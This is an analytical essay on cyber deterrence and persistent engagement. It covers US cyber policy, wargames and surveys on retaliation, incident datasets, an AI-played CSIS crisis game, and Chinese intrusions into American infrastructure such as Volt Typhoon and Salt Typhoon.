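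None of this is specific to cyber operations. The public text neither permits nor forbids an AI agent to break into a foreign network without a person approving each step. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version of that directive exempted cyber capabilities. He also ordered a classified annex, which may contain rules on cyber operations.

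Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for fiscal year 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command said in its budget documents that it needs AI to identify malicious activity and respond faster than human operators can alone. The March strategy also commits the government to using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to defend networks and disrupt adversaries.

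The rules for private companies are much more detailed. In March 2026 it was still illegal for a company to hack its attackers, as CSIS pointed out. On 12 August Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which sets up a programme for vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems. The companies act on the government's behalf and under its control, which is meant to keep them within the law on computer crime. The main limits are:

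- One director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security review every proposed operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts.
- The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.
- A company that finds it has strayed into an American's systems must stop and notify the government.
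- The targets must be criminal groups, not foreign governments.

The last limit is loose, because a group counts as criminal unless it is part of a foreign government or works entirely under one's direction, and officials are to assume that neither is true unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary. An American company could therefore lawfully attack hackers whom Russia shelters or sometimes directs. Russian officials might well see this as an American attack on a Russian proxy. If states learn each other's limits from their actions, contractors' attacks on such groups will make those limits harder to learn.

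The public text of the August memorandum contains no rule on AI. Officials may use automation to streamline the programme, and they must approve each operation in writing, but the memorandum does not specify how much of an approved operation a company may hand over to an AI agent. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes that governments authorise defensive agents in advance to take narrow, reversible steps, such as cutting a connection, on systems the agents' owners control. Entering anyone else's network would still need a government's decision.

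Former officials are split on the programme. CyberScoop quotes Jason Kitka, formerly of Cyber Command, calling the memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". Josh Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, welcomed it. RUSI's analysis suggests that disruption by private companies might work against criminals but not against states. In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that in mid-October the government was still recruiting people to run the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

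### Healey and Snyder's test

Jason Healey, who has twice worked on cyber policy at the White House, and the political scientist Jack Snyder propose judging persistent engagement by whether states attack less often or less severely. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), they see neither after eight years. They accept that defenders have made attacks harder, but think the consequences of hostile campaigns keep getting worse. When Cyber Command's leaders report to Congress, they list dozens of activities but never mention an adversary backing down.

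The test is fair because stability in cyberspace is Cyber Command's own stated goal. Healey and Snyder's verdict is less certain, because they offer it as a judgement, give no counts of attacks, and concede that some successes may be secret.

They attribute the failure to the lack of any mechanism in cyberspace to pull rivals back towards a balance. When each side regards offence as vital to its security, a response tends to provoke a bigger response. Tacit bargaining also requires both sides to recognise when someone has broken the rules, and often they don't. American intelligence agencies judged that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore wealth, and the Olympic doping scandal as American efforts to defame Russia. He may have thought he was retaliating, while Americans saw an unprovoked attack.

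Agencies of the same government can also send conflicting messages. Healey and Snyder imagine the US military accepting a Chinese intrusion as ordinary spying while the Justice Department indicts the hackers responsible. Officials in Beijing would struggle to tell what the United States was willing to tolerate.

Whether rivals keep to limits depends largely on what they want. In a balanced competition, neither side seeks or expects overall supremacy, and each tries to do as well as it can within a limited contest. Escalation would do each side more harm than good, so both can keep to the limits out of prudence, even without agreed rules. In a competition for dominance, both sides still avoid all-out conflict, but each hopes to shift the balance decisively and impose its own rules. Losing would then be very damaging, so both will run greater risks before giving way. Agreed rules are more necessary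 in this kind of competition, but also harder to negotiate.

Healey and Snyder think the theorists assume roughly balanced competition, while American leaders increasingly want dominance. Sutton has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain", and the new head of Cyber Command comes from special operations, where the culture favours action more than in signals intelligence. Officials often talk about dominance when asking Congress for money, so the language alone does not prove much. But rivals also hear it and have little reason to assume it is only talk.

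Both outcomes have historical precedents. In 1898 Britain forced France to back down over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, without a war. The great powers also got through several crises after 1905 without fighting each other, but the crisis of 1914 led to the First World War.

Healey and Snyder consider diplomacy a better precedent for success. From 2013 the Obama administration put sustained political pressure on China over the theft of commercial secrets, and senior American officials and the security firm FireEye later reported that the theft had fallen steeply. It did not stop, as the break-in at the New Jersey aircraft servicing company showed. Still, a large reduction in activity below the threshold of armed conflict is hard to reconcile with Fischerkeller and Harknett's claim that deterrence fails there.

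### The theorists' replies

Fischerkeller and Harknett argued in 2021 that continuous operations were meant to stop the United States losing ground, not to deter anyone. They would do this by preventing some of rivals' operations, limiting the harm from others and countering the rest. Fischerkeller and Harknett distinguish deterrence, which makes attacks less likely, from defence, which makes them less damaging. On this view, counting attempts measures the wrong thing, because a rival could try just as often and gain less each time.

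This addresses half of the test, but Healey and Snyder also asked whether attacks have become less severe. American officials also did intend to deter. According to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan*, Sutton told the Senate that the Pentagon's new strategy should give the president options "to deter conflict". The March strategy also includes threats of punishment. The theorists can fairly say that this is not their theory, but their theory helped inspire the policy.

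Supporters of the policy can also argue that nobody knows how many attacks the United States would have suffered since 2018 without it. States have been moving more of their business online, so attacks might otherwise have grown faster. This is a reasonable point, but in 2021 the theorists of persistent engagement treated the growing frequency, scale and sophistication of attacks as proof that deterrence had failed, although nobody knew how many attacks there would have been without deterrence. If growth in attacks before 2018 counts against deterrence, growth since then should count against persistent engagement.

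Proponents of continuous operations could answer that nobody has properly tried their approach. Three years after Cyber Command adopted it, they still described American strategy as centred on deterrence. Healey anticipated this argument in 2018, when he asked the Pentagon to set criteria and a deadline for success. He warned that without them, its officials could always claim to be close to success and ask for a little more freedom to act.

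### Explanation or description

Cyber persistence theory explains well why states hack each other constantly. Opportunities never run out, gains add up, and waiting puts a state at a disadvantage. The theory is much weaker at explaining why states stop where they do. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves attribute the absence of attacks on the scale of war to military deterrence. Agreed competition would add a separate explanation only if states had learned their limits from one another. In that case, a state that overstepped should pull back after its rival responded and stay back, and over the years the limits should become clearer and violations rarer. Healey and Snyder see no sign of this, and Chinese pre-positioning in American infrastructure suggests that the two governments still disagree about what is acceptable.

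Another, simpler explanation is that the great powers have avoided attacking each other directly by any means, not just through computers. Healey and Snyder suspect that cyberspace appears stable because of this wider peace, in which case the stability could end when the peace does. Without evidence that states learned their limits from each other, "agreed competition" mostly describes, rather than explains, the fact that they usually stay below the threshold.

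The two theories agree about much of the record, so only some questions can separate them:

| Question | If mutual vulnerability restrains states | If cyber persistence theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Why are lesser operations constant? | Victims seldom retaliate against them | Connected states can always gain from them |
| Why are severe attacks rare? | Each side fears serious harm in return | Military deterrence, and limits that rivals have learned |
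| What happens when one state holds back? | Its rival has a reason to hold back too | Its rival gains ground |
| Who suffers the worst attacks? | States that cannot hit back | States that give up the initiative |

American caution in 2016 is consistent with both persistence theory and restraint through mutual vulnerability. Russia kept probing election systems while the White House held back, as persistence theory would predict. But Russia did not change any votes, which Rice had feared it would do if provoked. A more useful test is whether a weak state can protect itself without being able to retaliate. If persistence theory is right, a weak state with energetic cyber defenders can do a lot to protect itself. If restraint depends on mutual vulnerability, that state will keep attracting attacks until it can hurt the attacker.

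## What wargames, surveys and incident counts show

When a threat prevents a cyberattack, researchers have no event to count. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) imagine a country, Purple, that threatens another, Green, with a nuclear strike if Green attacks Purple's infrastructure. Green does not attack, which may be because the threat worked or because Green never planned an attack.

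Some researchers have put people into simulated crises or asked the public how their government should respond to an attack. Others have counted publicly known cyber operations and looked at what followed.

### Tantalus

Booth and Reddie's team designed an online wargame, Tantalus, to record the moment when a threat changes a player's mind. Three players each lead an imaginary country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024) explains that a game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, each with four phases:

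1. **Planning:** each player chooses an action, such as espionage or a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack.
2. **Threats:** players can threaten one another.
3. **Revision:** a player whose planned action has drawn a threat can change it.
4. **Execution:** the final actions take effect.

The researchers can compare what each player planned with what they did after a threat. Anyone could play, and the researchers collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

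The early design in *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how much work it takes to study deterrence in a game. If there are only two players and one's loss is always the other's gain, each should hurt the other whenever it can, and a promise to hold back means nothing. The designers therefore wanted three players. They also planned to give each player a goal that required harming another, so that there would be attacks to deter. Players would choose threats from a menu and could not chat, so the researchers could record every threat.

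Booth and Reddie report that threats of cyberattack changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. They also found that threats deterred players from cyberattacks about as well as from conventional attacks, yet players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyber operation than when they faced a conventional attack. Booth and Reddie suspect that players had resigned themselves to being hacked, and argue that states may be neglecting an effective way to deter cyberattacks.

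The first result is evidence against the view that cyberattacks are inherently harder to deter. But it covers threats of every kind, including nuclear ones, so it does not show that fear of a cyberattack in return restrains people. The second result suggests this fear is relatively weak, although Booth and Reddie do not report how cyber threats compared with conventional ones.

Players may also have had another reason for making so few threats. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports early signs from the project that players were less willing to make a threat if it might reveal a cyber capability. If players mostly wanted to answer cyber operations in kind, they may have kept quiet to protect their capabilities, not because they thought hacking was inevitable.

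Booth and Reddie's article gives no effect sizes or margins of error. "Just as likely" could mean that the two rates were almost identical, or that the sample was too small to reveal a difference. Only players who had received a relevant threat could revise their plans, so there is no baseline for how many would have done so without one. The missing baseline makes it hard to say how often threats worked, but it matters less for the comparison between cyber and conventional attacks.

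Tantalus also gave the countries nearly equal capabilities, so it cannot show whether states attack only opponents that cannot retaliate. And its players responded to explicit threats, whereas mutual vulnerability is supposed to restrain states even when nobody makes a threat.

### Vulnerable teams in a mild and a severe crisis

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer came closer to testing mutual vulnerability itself. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. They randomly assigned each team to have a cyber exploit against the neighbour, to learn that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them, both, or neither. The exploit was a way to break into the other state's nuclear command system and probably stop it from launching.

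Every team was meant to plan a response to two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

| Team | Used the exploit in the milder crisis | Used it in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
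| No exploit | Not applicable | Just over 30% wrote one into their plans anyway | 0% |

In the milder crisis, teams that were vulnerable were about half as likely to attack as teams that were not, but this restraint disappeared in the severe crisis. For some teams, vulnerability became a reason to attack. One team assumed that the neighbour had already compromised its nuclear command system, and attacked the neighbour's system to buy time.

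These percentages come from small groups, with about 29 teams per condition if teams were split evenly. That makes the gap six or seven teams in the milder crisis and only about three in the severe one. The severe-crisis result is therefore better evidence that vulnerability stopped restraining teams than that it made them more aggressive.

The pattern matches Healey and Jervis's warning about acute crises and fits the simple model. A country under invasion has more to gain from a cyberattack and less to lose, because its enemy is already doing it serious harm.

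Nuclear command systems are an unusual target, however, because a successful attack on one could prevent the victim from retaliating with nuclear weapons. This gives each side a reason to strike first. Blacking out a city would leave the victim's armed forces able to respond, so results from the severe crisis may understate how much mutual vulnerability would protect power grids and water systems.

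The players also trusted their own exploit more than they feared their neighbour's, even though the briefing described both in nearly the same words. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument for restraint, that each side knows what the other can do to it. Leaders might receive accurate intelligence about their own weaknesses and still give it too little weight.

Vulnerability did make many players more cautious about nuclear weapons. Among those with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear restraint. But some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. This might deter the neighbour, but it would also make an accidental launch more likely.

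### Public support for retaliation

The argument for restraint also depends on whether the victim would respond to an attack. Voters' opinions may affect whether a democratic government does, and researchers have studied those opinions with survey experiments. Participants are randomly assigned to read different versions of a story, then say what their government should do.

*Responding to Uncertainty* cites a 2019 finding by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Nye reads international law as judging an attack by its consequences rather than the tool used, but the public seems to consider the tool as well. The reason is unclear, since other research suggests that people have similar psychological reactions to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism.

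Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that Americans' support for retaliatory airstrikes rose sharply when a cyberattack killed Americans. This supports Blagden's argument that a weak response to something like the Sony hack is little evidence of how a government would respond to a deadly blackout.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey experiment in which 800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose how to respond to a cyber intrusion. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted an offensive cyber operation.

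Results like these suggest a lower risk of escalation, but also weaker deterrence. An attacker who expects the victim's public to oppose retaliation has less reason to hold back, at least if nobody dies. In the simple model, public reluctance lowers q, the chance that the victim retaliates.

Survey respondents are not national leaders, and Reddie and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how differently political elites and the public make these choices. Surveys are also short and have no live opponent, and people tend to give answers that reflect their ideals more than how they would behave.

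Playing a wargame takes more effort than answering a survey. Players in Schneider and colleagues' game spent about three hours on the two crises and had to agree on a plan with their teammates. More than half were senior professionals, and 27% had worked in government. But the neighbour never reacted to what they did, so they faced no consequences, just like survey respondents. Tantalus has live opponents, but members of the public can play it without government experience.

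Wargames, surveys and incident counts largely agree that cyberattacks rarely lead to wider conflict. Because each method has different weaknesses, this agreement justifies more confidence in the finding. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, noted that studies based on real incidents, surveys and simulations had all found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

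### Counting known operations

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen maintain a dataset of cyber operations between rival states. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019) uses it to study 272 major operations from 2000 to 2016. The paper sorts them into espionage, disruption (such as floods of junk traffic) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's networks or their functions). It also records whether the victim of each operation retaliated with a cyber operation within a year.

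| Type of operation | Number | Share that drew a cyber response |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 28% |
| Disruption | 89 | 34% |
| Degradation | 35 | 49% |

The most harmful type of operation was the most likely to draw a response, as the argument for restraint would predict. But espionage drew a response much more often than the 2% in the simple model's invented example, partly because the dataset covers major operations and not routine spying. Retaliation is also hard to tell from the next planned operation when two countries hack each other all the time.

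Valeriano and Jensen conclude that attacks do not lead to more attacks and that responses are rarely more severe than the original operation. Their figures support a weaker claim. Only about one operation in nine led to a more severe response, but of the 88 responses in their table, 30 (about a third) were more severe than the original operation, 39 were as severe and 19 were milder.

Twenty of those 30 escalations followed operations that scored only 1 or 2 on the severity scale, which goes up to 10. Fifteen operations scored 5 or 6, and all six responses to them were milder. Nothing in the dataset reached 7, where the scale begins to indicate lasting national damage and death.

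Valeriano and Jensen think states use aggressive cyber operations sparingly mainly because these don't work very well, although mutual vulnerability would predict the same ceiling. Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4%, seem to have produced even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other tools, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. On this account, states hold back because they have little to gain, which is one of the motives that can be mistaken for restraint.

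Concessions are a narrow measure of success, however, because the exploitation that cyber persistence theory describes does not require them. The 4% figure shows that hacking is a poor way to force a government to change its policy, but it does not measure how much states gain from hacking in other ways.

Cyber operations may also give states a safer way to respond to other kinds of dispute. After Turkey shot down a Russian military aircraft, floods of junk traffic hit Turkish government websites and state-owned banks. Valeriano and Jensen see this as a substitute for a riskier military response. If so, the low rate of escalation partly reflects how states choose to use cyber operations, rather than fear of what a larger cyberattack would bring.

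All of these counts leave out operations that never became public. Reddie and colleagues warn that incident data may overrepresent attacks by non-state groups using common tools, because governments are more likely to keep sophisticated state operations secret. Hidden attacks and hidden retaliation would both make states look more restrained than they are. The counts are more reliable for the worst attacks, because a government could hardly hide a nationwide blackout, though it could lie about the cause.

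Valeriano and Jensen's figures also stop in 2016, before Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement and before AI systems could do much of an attacker's work. They include no severe crisis between great powers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* pointed out that there was no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and that academic research gave no basis for confidence that they would not escalate one. Buchanan and Cunningham describe one way they could, in which a government mistakes an intruder's spying for preparations to attack and decides to strike first. Schneider and colleagues' severe crisis is another reason not to assume that peacetime restraint would last.

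### Red Kraken

More recently, on 21 July 2026, the American think tank CSIS ran a tabletop game of such a crisis with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played Washington and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

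The game's scenario began in the summer of 2027, with a Chinese military exercise effectively quarantining Taiwan. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to send forces. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were traditional parts of the transport system, such as ports and railways. The other five involved AI and data, including logistics software and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads). A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

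The game had three moves, and each time the Americans chose what to defend, they showed the agent, Red Kraken, what they had left exposed. Red Kraken first concentrated on ports on the American West Coast and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the American team protected the main transport hubs, the agent kept attacking ports but also attacked the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with the government. In the third move, it targeted undefended AI logistics software and tried to corrupt the data that people used to make decisions.

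The game is useful for finding weak points in the transport system, but it cannot show whether Beijing would hold back, because the scenario started with China moving against Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks. The rules gave Beijing tokens to attack with and Washington tokens to defend with. CSIS describes no way for the Americans to retaliate and no cost to China's own economy. In the simple model, p × q × C is therefore zero, so any attack with something to gain is worth making, for a cautious Chinese government as much as for a reckless one.

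The agent's training has a similar problem. Documented Chinese operations don't include attacks that Chinese leaders considered and rejected, and an agent would need such examples to learn when Beijing shows restraint. CSIS thinks the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but it reports no comparison between the agent's decisions and those Chinese leaders made in a real crisis.

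A game could test restraint if Beijing could keep its tokens without losing the game, and if Washington could spend some of its own on retaliation. The designers could then run it many times, varying how badly American retaliation would hurt China, to see whether Beijing attacked less as its exposure grew. CSIS recommends that future exercises vary the risk of escalation. Even then, a game with an AI agent would show how the agent responds to that risk, and researchers would still need evidence that China's leaders respond the same way.

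## China and the United States inside each other's infrastructure

China and the United States are an obvious test of whether mutual vulnerability restrains cyberattacks. Both run their economies and armed forces on computer networks, and both have very capable hackers. Since 2023 American officials have accused China of keeping hidden access to the systems behind American power, water and transport. China denies this and accuses the United States of similar intrusions. Neither country is publicly known to have used such access to black out a city or cut off a water supply in the other, and analysts disagree about why.

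### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese state. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), by Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon, describes intrusions into utilities and transport in the United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Warns China of Cyber Retaliation Over Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) reports that the group had been inside some energy and water networks for more than a year. In February 2024 American agencies said they had seen signs of access lasting at least five years in some victims' networks.

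Intruders like these are hard to find because they bring few tools of their own. In CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, Nikita Shah explains that Chinese hackers increasingly break in through routers and firewalls and then use legitimate tools already on the victim's system. They also disguise their traffic by sending it through large covert networks.

American officials infer that Volt Typhoon is preparing sabotage, partly because a water plant's control systems hold little information worth stealing. In January 2024 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves to "wreak havoc" on American infrastructure. The Diplomat's *In a Crisis, Could China Coerce Taiwan Through Cyberspace?* (2024) says the likely aim is to stop the United States from helping Taiwan in a war.

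Salt Typhoon is mainly an espionage operation. In October 2024 the American government announced that the group had broken into major telecommunications companies and reached sensitive communications. The hackers could pick out individuals in the data, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) and RUSI's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* both distinguish Salt Typhoon from Volt Typhoon's preparations for disruption.

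The two operations may also belong to different parts of the Chinese state. A guest on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that China's military hackers usually prepare disruptive attacks, while the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, usually collects this sort of intelligence. If so, giving up Volt Typhoon's access would mean giving up part of a war plan, a much bigger concession for Beijing than spying less.

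Nobody outside China knows how much of this access remains. In May 2026, Shah wrote that the United States could not confidently say it had removed Salt Typhoon from its telecommunications networks. The same month, *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) described Volt Typhoon as still present in power grids, water plants and transport systems.

American authorities have had more success against the hackers' equipment. *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* (Adam Segal, Council on Foreign Relations) lists three operations against Chinese hackers. In 2024 the authorities disabled a network of thousands of hijacked internet-connected devices, and in 2025 they removed malware from more than 4,000 American computers. In August 2026 they seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used to target NASA and the Federal Reserve, in a campaign that *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed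 hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) described as lasting years. Seizing equipment can cut off a route into a network, but it does not show that the intruders have left.

Volt Typhoon kept much of this access during years when Cyber Command was already practising persistent engagement. Ferren, Segal and Doshi's *The Cyber Gap* concludes that American offensive operations disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. This fits poorly with cyber persistence theory, which holds that continuous operations should stop rivals from accumulating gains. However, China might have even more access without the American operations.

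### Chinese denials and accusations

China has long rejected accusations of hacking. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook* finds that, after the Volt Typhoon attribution in 2023, China began publishing its own reports to refute the charge. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, and that American intelligence agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win money from Congress.

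Outsiders cannot fully check the American case because some of the evidence is secret. But several allied governments joined the 2023 warning, and private security companies also traced the group to China. The ransomware explanation also fits the behaviour poorly, since a criminal gang has little reason to stay hidden in a water utility for years without demanding money.

China's own accusations are quite specific. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. The police said the NSA had also targeted energy, transport and water systems in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, after compromising the phones of its staff. The ministry warned that damage to the centre could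 disrupt communications, finance and power supplies.

China often responds to accusations of espionage by accusing the United States and its allies, as The Cipher Brief's *The Looming Chinese Cyber Threat in the U.S.* points out. Some of China's accusations may still be true. The United States hid code in Iranian networks for Nitro Zeus, so it is willing to prepare attacks on another country's infrastructure, and Trump has acknowledged that it hacks China. None of this confirms China's accusations about Harbin or the time centre.

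The public record of Chinese access to American infrastructure is much more detailed than the record of American access to China's. But American agencies and security companies publish a great deal about the intrusions they find, so the difference is weak evidence about which country has more access.

### How even the exposure is

Ferren and colleagues argue that a gap is widening in China's favour, because China can threaten systems the United States needs to fight, govern and function, while the United States lacks the defences or credible threats to change China's behaviour. Shah calls China a peer competitor that is ahead in some areas, and cites a Dutch military intelligence judgement that the two countries are evenly matched in offensive operations.

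China is also vulnerable. McAuliffe and Mulvenon describe its policy of "informatization", which has put digital networks at the centre of the economy, the government and the armed forces. An army that relies on networked command systems is more exposed to anyone who can break into them, though McAuliffe and Mulvenon present the policy as a source of Chinese strength. China Books Review's *Before parity* adds that major Chinese platforms, designed to suit government surveillance, would give a capable attacker an unusually large target. Shah takes China's recent emphasis on "technical resilience" as recognition that its defences need work.

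Mutual vulnerability can restrain China and the United States even if one is more exposed than the other. Each only has to be able to do the other more harm than the other would gain by attacking, and in peacetime both probably can. It is less clear that each government knows what the other could do, or expects it to retaliate.

### The signals

At a secret meeting with American officials in December 2024, a Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). The remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The report relies on unnamed sources, including a former American official, and China's foreign ministry called it a distortion of facts.

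If the Americans understood correctly, China made a threat without accepting responsibility for it. But the reported remarks did not specify what kind of support for Taiwan would lead to an attack, so Washington could not tell what it would have to do to avoid one.

The Trump administration first responded by threatening to retaliate. At a security conference in San Francisco in 2025, Alexei Bulazel, the National Security Council's senior director for cyber, answered a question about both Typhoons by warning, "If you come and do this to us, we'll punch back". He compared Volt Typhoon to a foreign military placing explosives around important buildings, and argued that doing nothing teaches an adversary that such behaviour is acceptable. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that he also considered cyberattacks very difficult to deter, and preferred to weaken attackers' capabilities and limit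 the damage.

A year later, Trump described the hacking as something both countries do. On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi Jinping and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). "What they do, we do too," Trump said. He said he had told Xi that the United States did a lot to China "that you don't know about". When reporters asked about the intrusions into infrastructure, he first replied "you don't know that", then said they were very possible.

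Segal thinks that equating the two sides' behaviour undermines any deterrent message to Beijing. Under the theory of mutual vulnerability, the effect would be more mixed. Reminding Xi that the United States has access to Chinese systems might make him expect more harm from retaliation (C in the simple model). But treating the intrusions as normal suggests that Washington won't punish them, which lowers q.

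The administration's written strategy does not resolve this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China* points out that the March 2026 strategy never mentions China, even though American intelligence agencies had called the country the most active and persistent cyber threat the year before.

Vish wants Washington to draw a clear line against access to systems that have no espionage value and are useful only for harming civilians. Access alone would break the rule, so nobody would have to prove the intruder's intent. This would help clarify one of the vaguest parts of American policy, but "no espionage value" is hard to apply, because a military planner might want to know how a port's power supply works even without any plan to cut it off. The United States would also have to decide whether to accept the same limit on its own hackers.

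### Three explanations for the unused access

China and the United States may each be keeping the ability to damage the other's infrastructure so that neither dares to attack. China may instead be preparing for a possible war, or it may want to use its access to American infrastructure to pressure Washington over Taiwan.

If China and the United States deter each other through access to each other's infrastructure, each should leave the other's power and water running even in a serious crisis, and each should want the other to know roughly what it could do. Trump's account of his conversation with Xi fits this, and so does the lack of disruption so far. But China denies having the access, and its hackers went to great lengths to stay hidden, even though access can't deter a country that doesn't know about it.

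The two governments also don't act as though they accept being vulnerable to each other. American authorities dismantle the hackers' equipment when they can, and China is trying to make its systems more resilient. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, which helped keep each vulnerable to the other, but Washington and Beijing have no equivalent for cyberattacks.

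If China is preparing for war, it would probably stay hidden until it expects to fight, then attack systems whose loss would slow the American military. The long concealment, the apparent role of military hackers and the targets on Guam and in transport all fit this explanation. It would also account for the lack of disruption even if China is not restrained, because a peacetime attack would expose access that China wants to keep.

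American retaliation might still worry China's leaders in a war, but probably less than in peacetime. Similarly, vulnerability stopped restraining teams in the severe crisis of Schneider and colleagues' wargame.

If China wants to coerce the United States, it would probably hint early in a crisis that it can disrupt American infrastructure. It might then cause small, reversible disruptions and demand that Washington stay out. The Diplomat argues that a confrontation below the threshold of war is more likely than an invasion of Taiwan. CSIS's *Securing Cyber and Space* describes nonlethal cyber and space operations as a low rung on the escalation ladder. It also suggests that China might not have to encircle Taiwan physically if it could cut the island's links to the world.

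That analysis is about pressure on Taiwan. Pressure on the United States would be riskier for Beijing, because disrupting American water supplies might draw the country into a conflict that China wanted to keep it out of. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, accepts that China is seeking leverage over US support for Taiwan. The best evidence for coercion is the December 2024 meeting, but that was a single ambiguous conversation.

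| Explanation | What China would do in a crisis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual hostage-holding | Leave American infrastructure alone while the United States can hit back | No known disruption; Trump's remarks to Xi | China hides and denies its access; both countries are trying to reduce their exposure |
| Preparation for war | Stay quiet, then strike military transport and communications | Long concealment; military hackers; targets on Guam | The reported hints in December 2024, which drew attention to the access |
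| Coercion over Taiwan | Hint, make demands and perhaps cause brief disruptions | The reported link between the intrusions and Taiwan | Official denials; no known specific demand |

These explanations can overlap. Access that China acquired for a war also gives it some leverage before one, and Ferren and colleagues attribute both aims to Beijing. The evidence best fits preparation for war, with coercion as a secondary benefit. Hostage-holding is a weak explanation for why China acquired the access, although fear of American retaliation may be one reason China has not used it.

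China may not have needed even that fear to hold back so far. It would have gained little from blacking out an American city while the two governments were negotiating over tariffs and chips, and it would have damaged an important customer. In the simple model, B has been low, so several years of quiet are very weak evidence of what China would do in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Changing China's calculations

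Segal and Ferren (2026), in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, argue that the United States needs a strategy to counter China's leverage. *The Cyber Gap*, which they wrote with Rush Doshi, recommends four kinds of measure:

- **Finding the intruders:** the government would put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure and require large technology companies to share what they know about threats.
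- **Raising the cost:** it would attack the infrastructure behind Chinese campaigns, seek more court-authorised takedowns, and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.
- **Making disruption harder:** it would hold companies liable for selling insecure products, set minimum security standards for critical sectors and use AI to fix software before attackers can exploit it.
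- **Rebuilding government capacity:** it would restore and eventually expand the federal government's ability to carry out the rest.

They accept that China would still find ways in. Their aim is to make each intrusion more expensive and less useful.

The defensive measures are the most promising, because they lower B whatever China's purpose is. A water system that recovers in an hour is of little use as a hostage, a military target or a means of coercion. Ferren, in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, criticises the administration for putting offence first while American cyber defences deteriorate.

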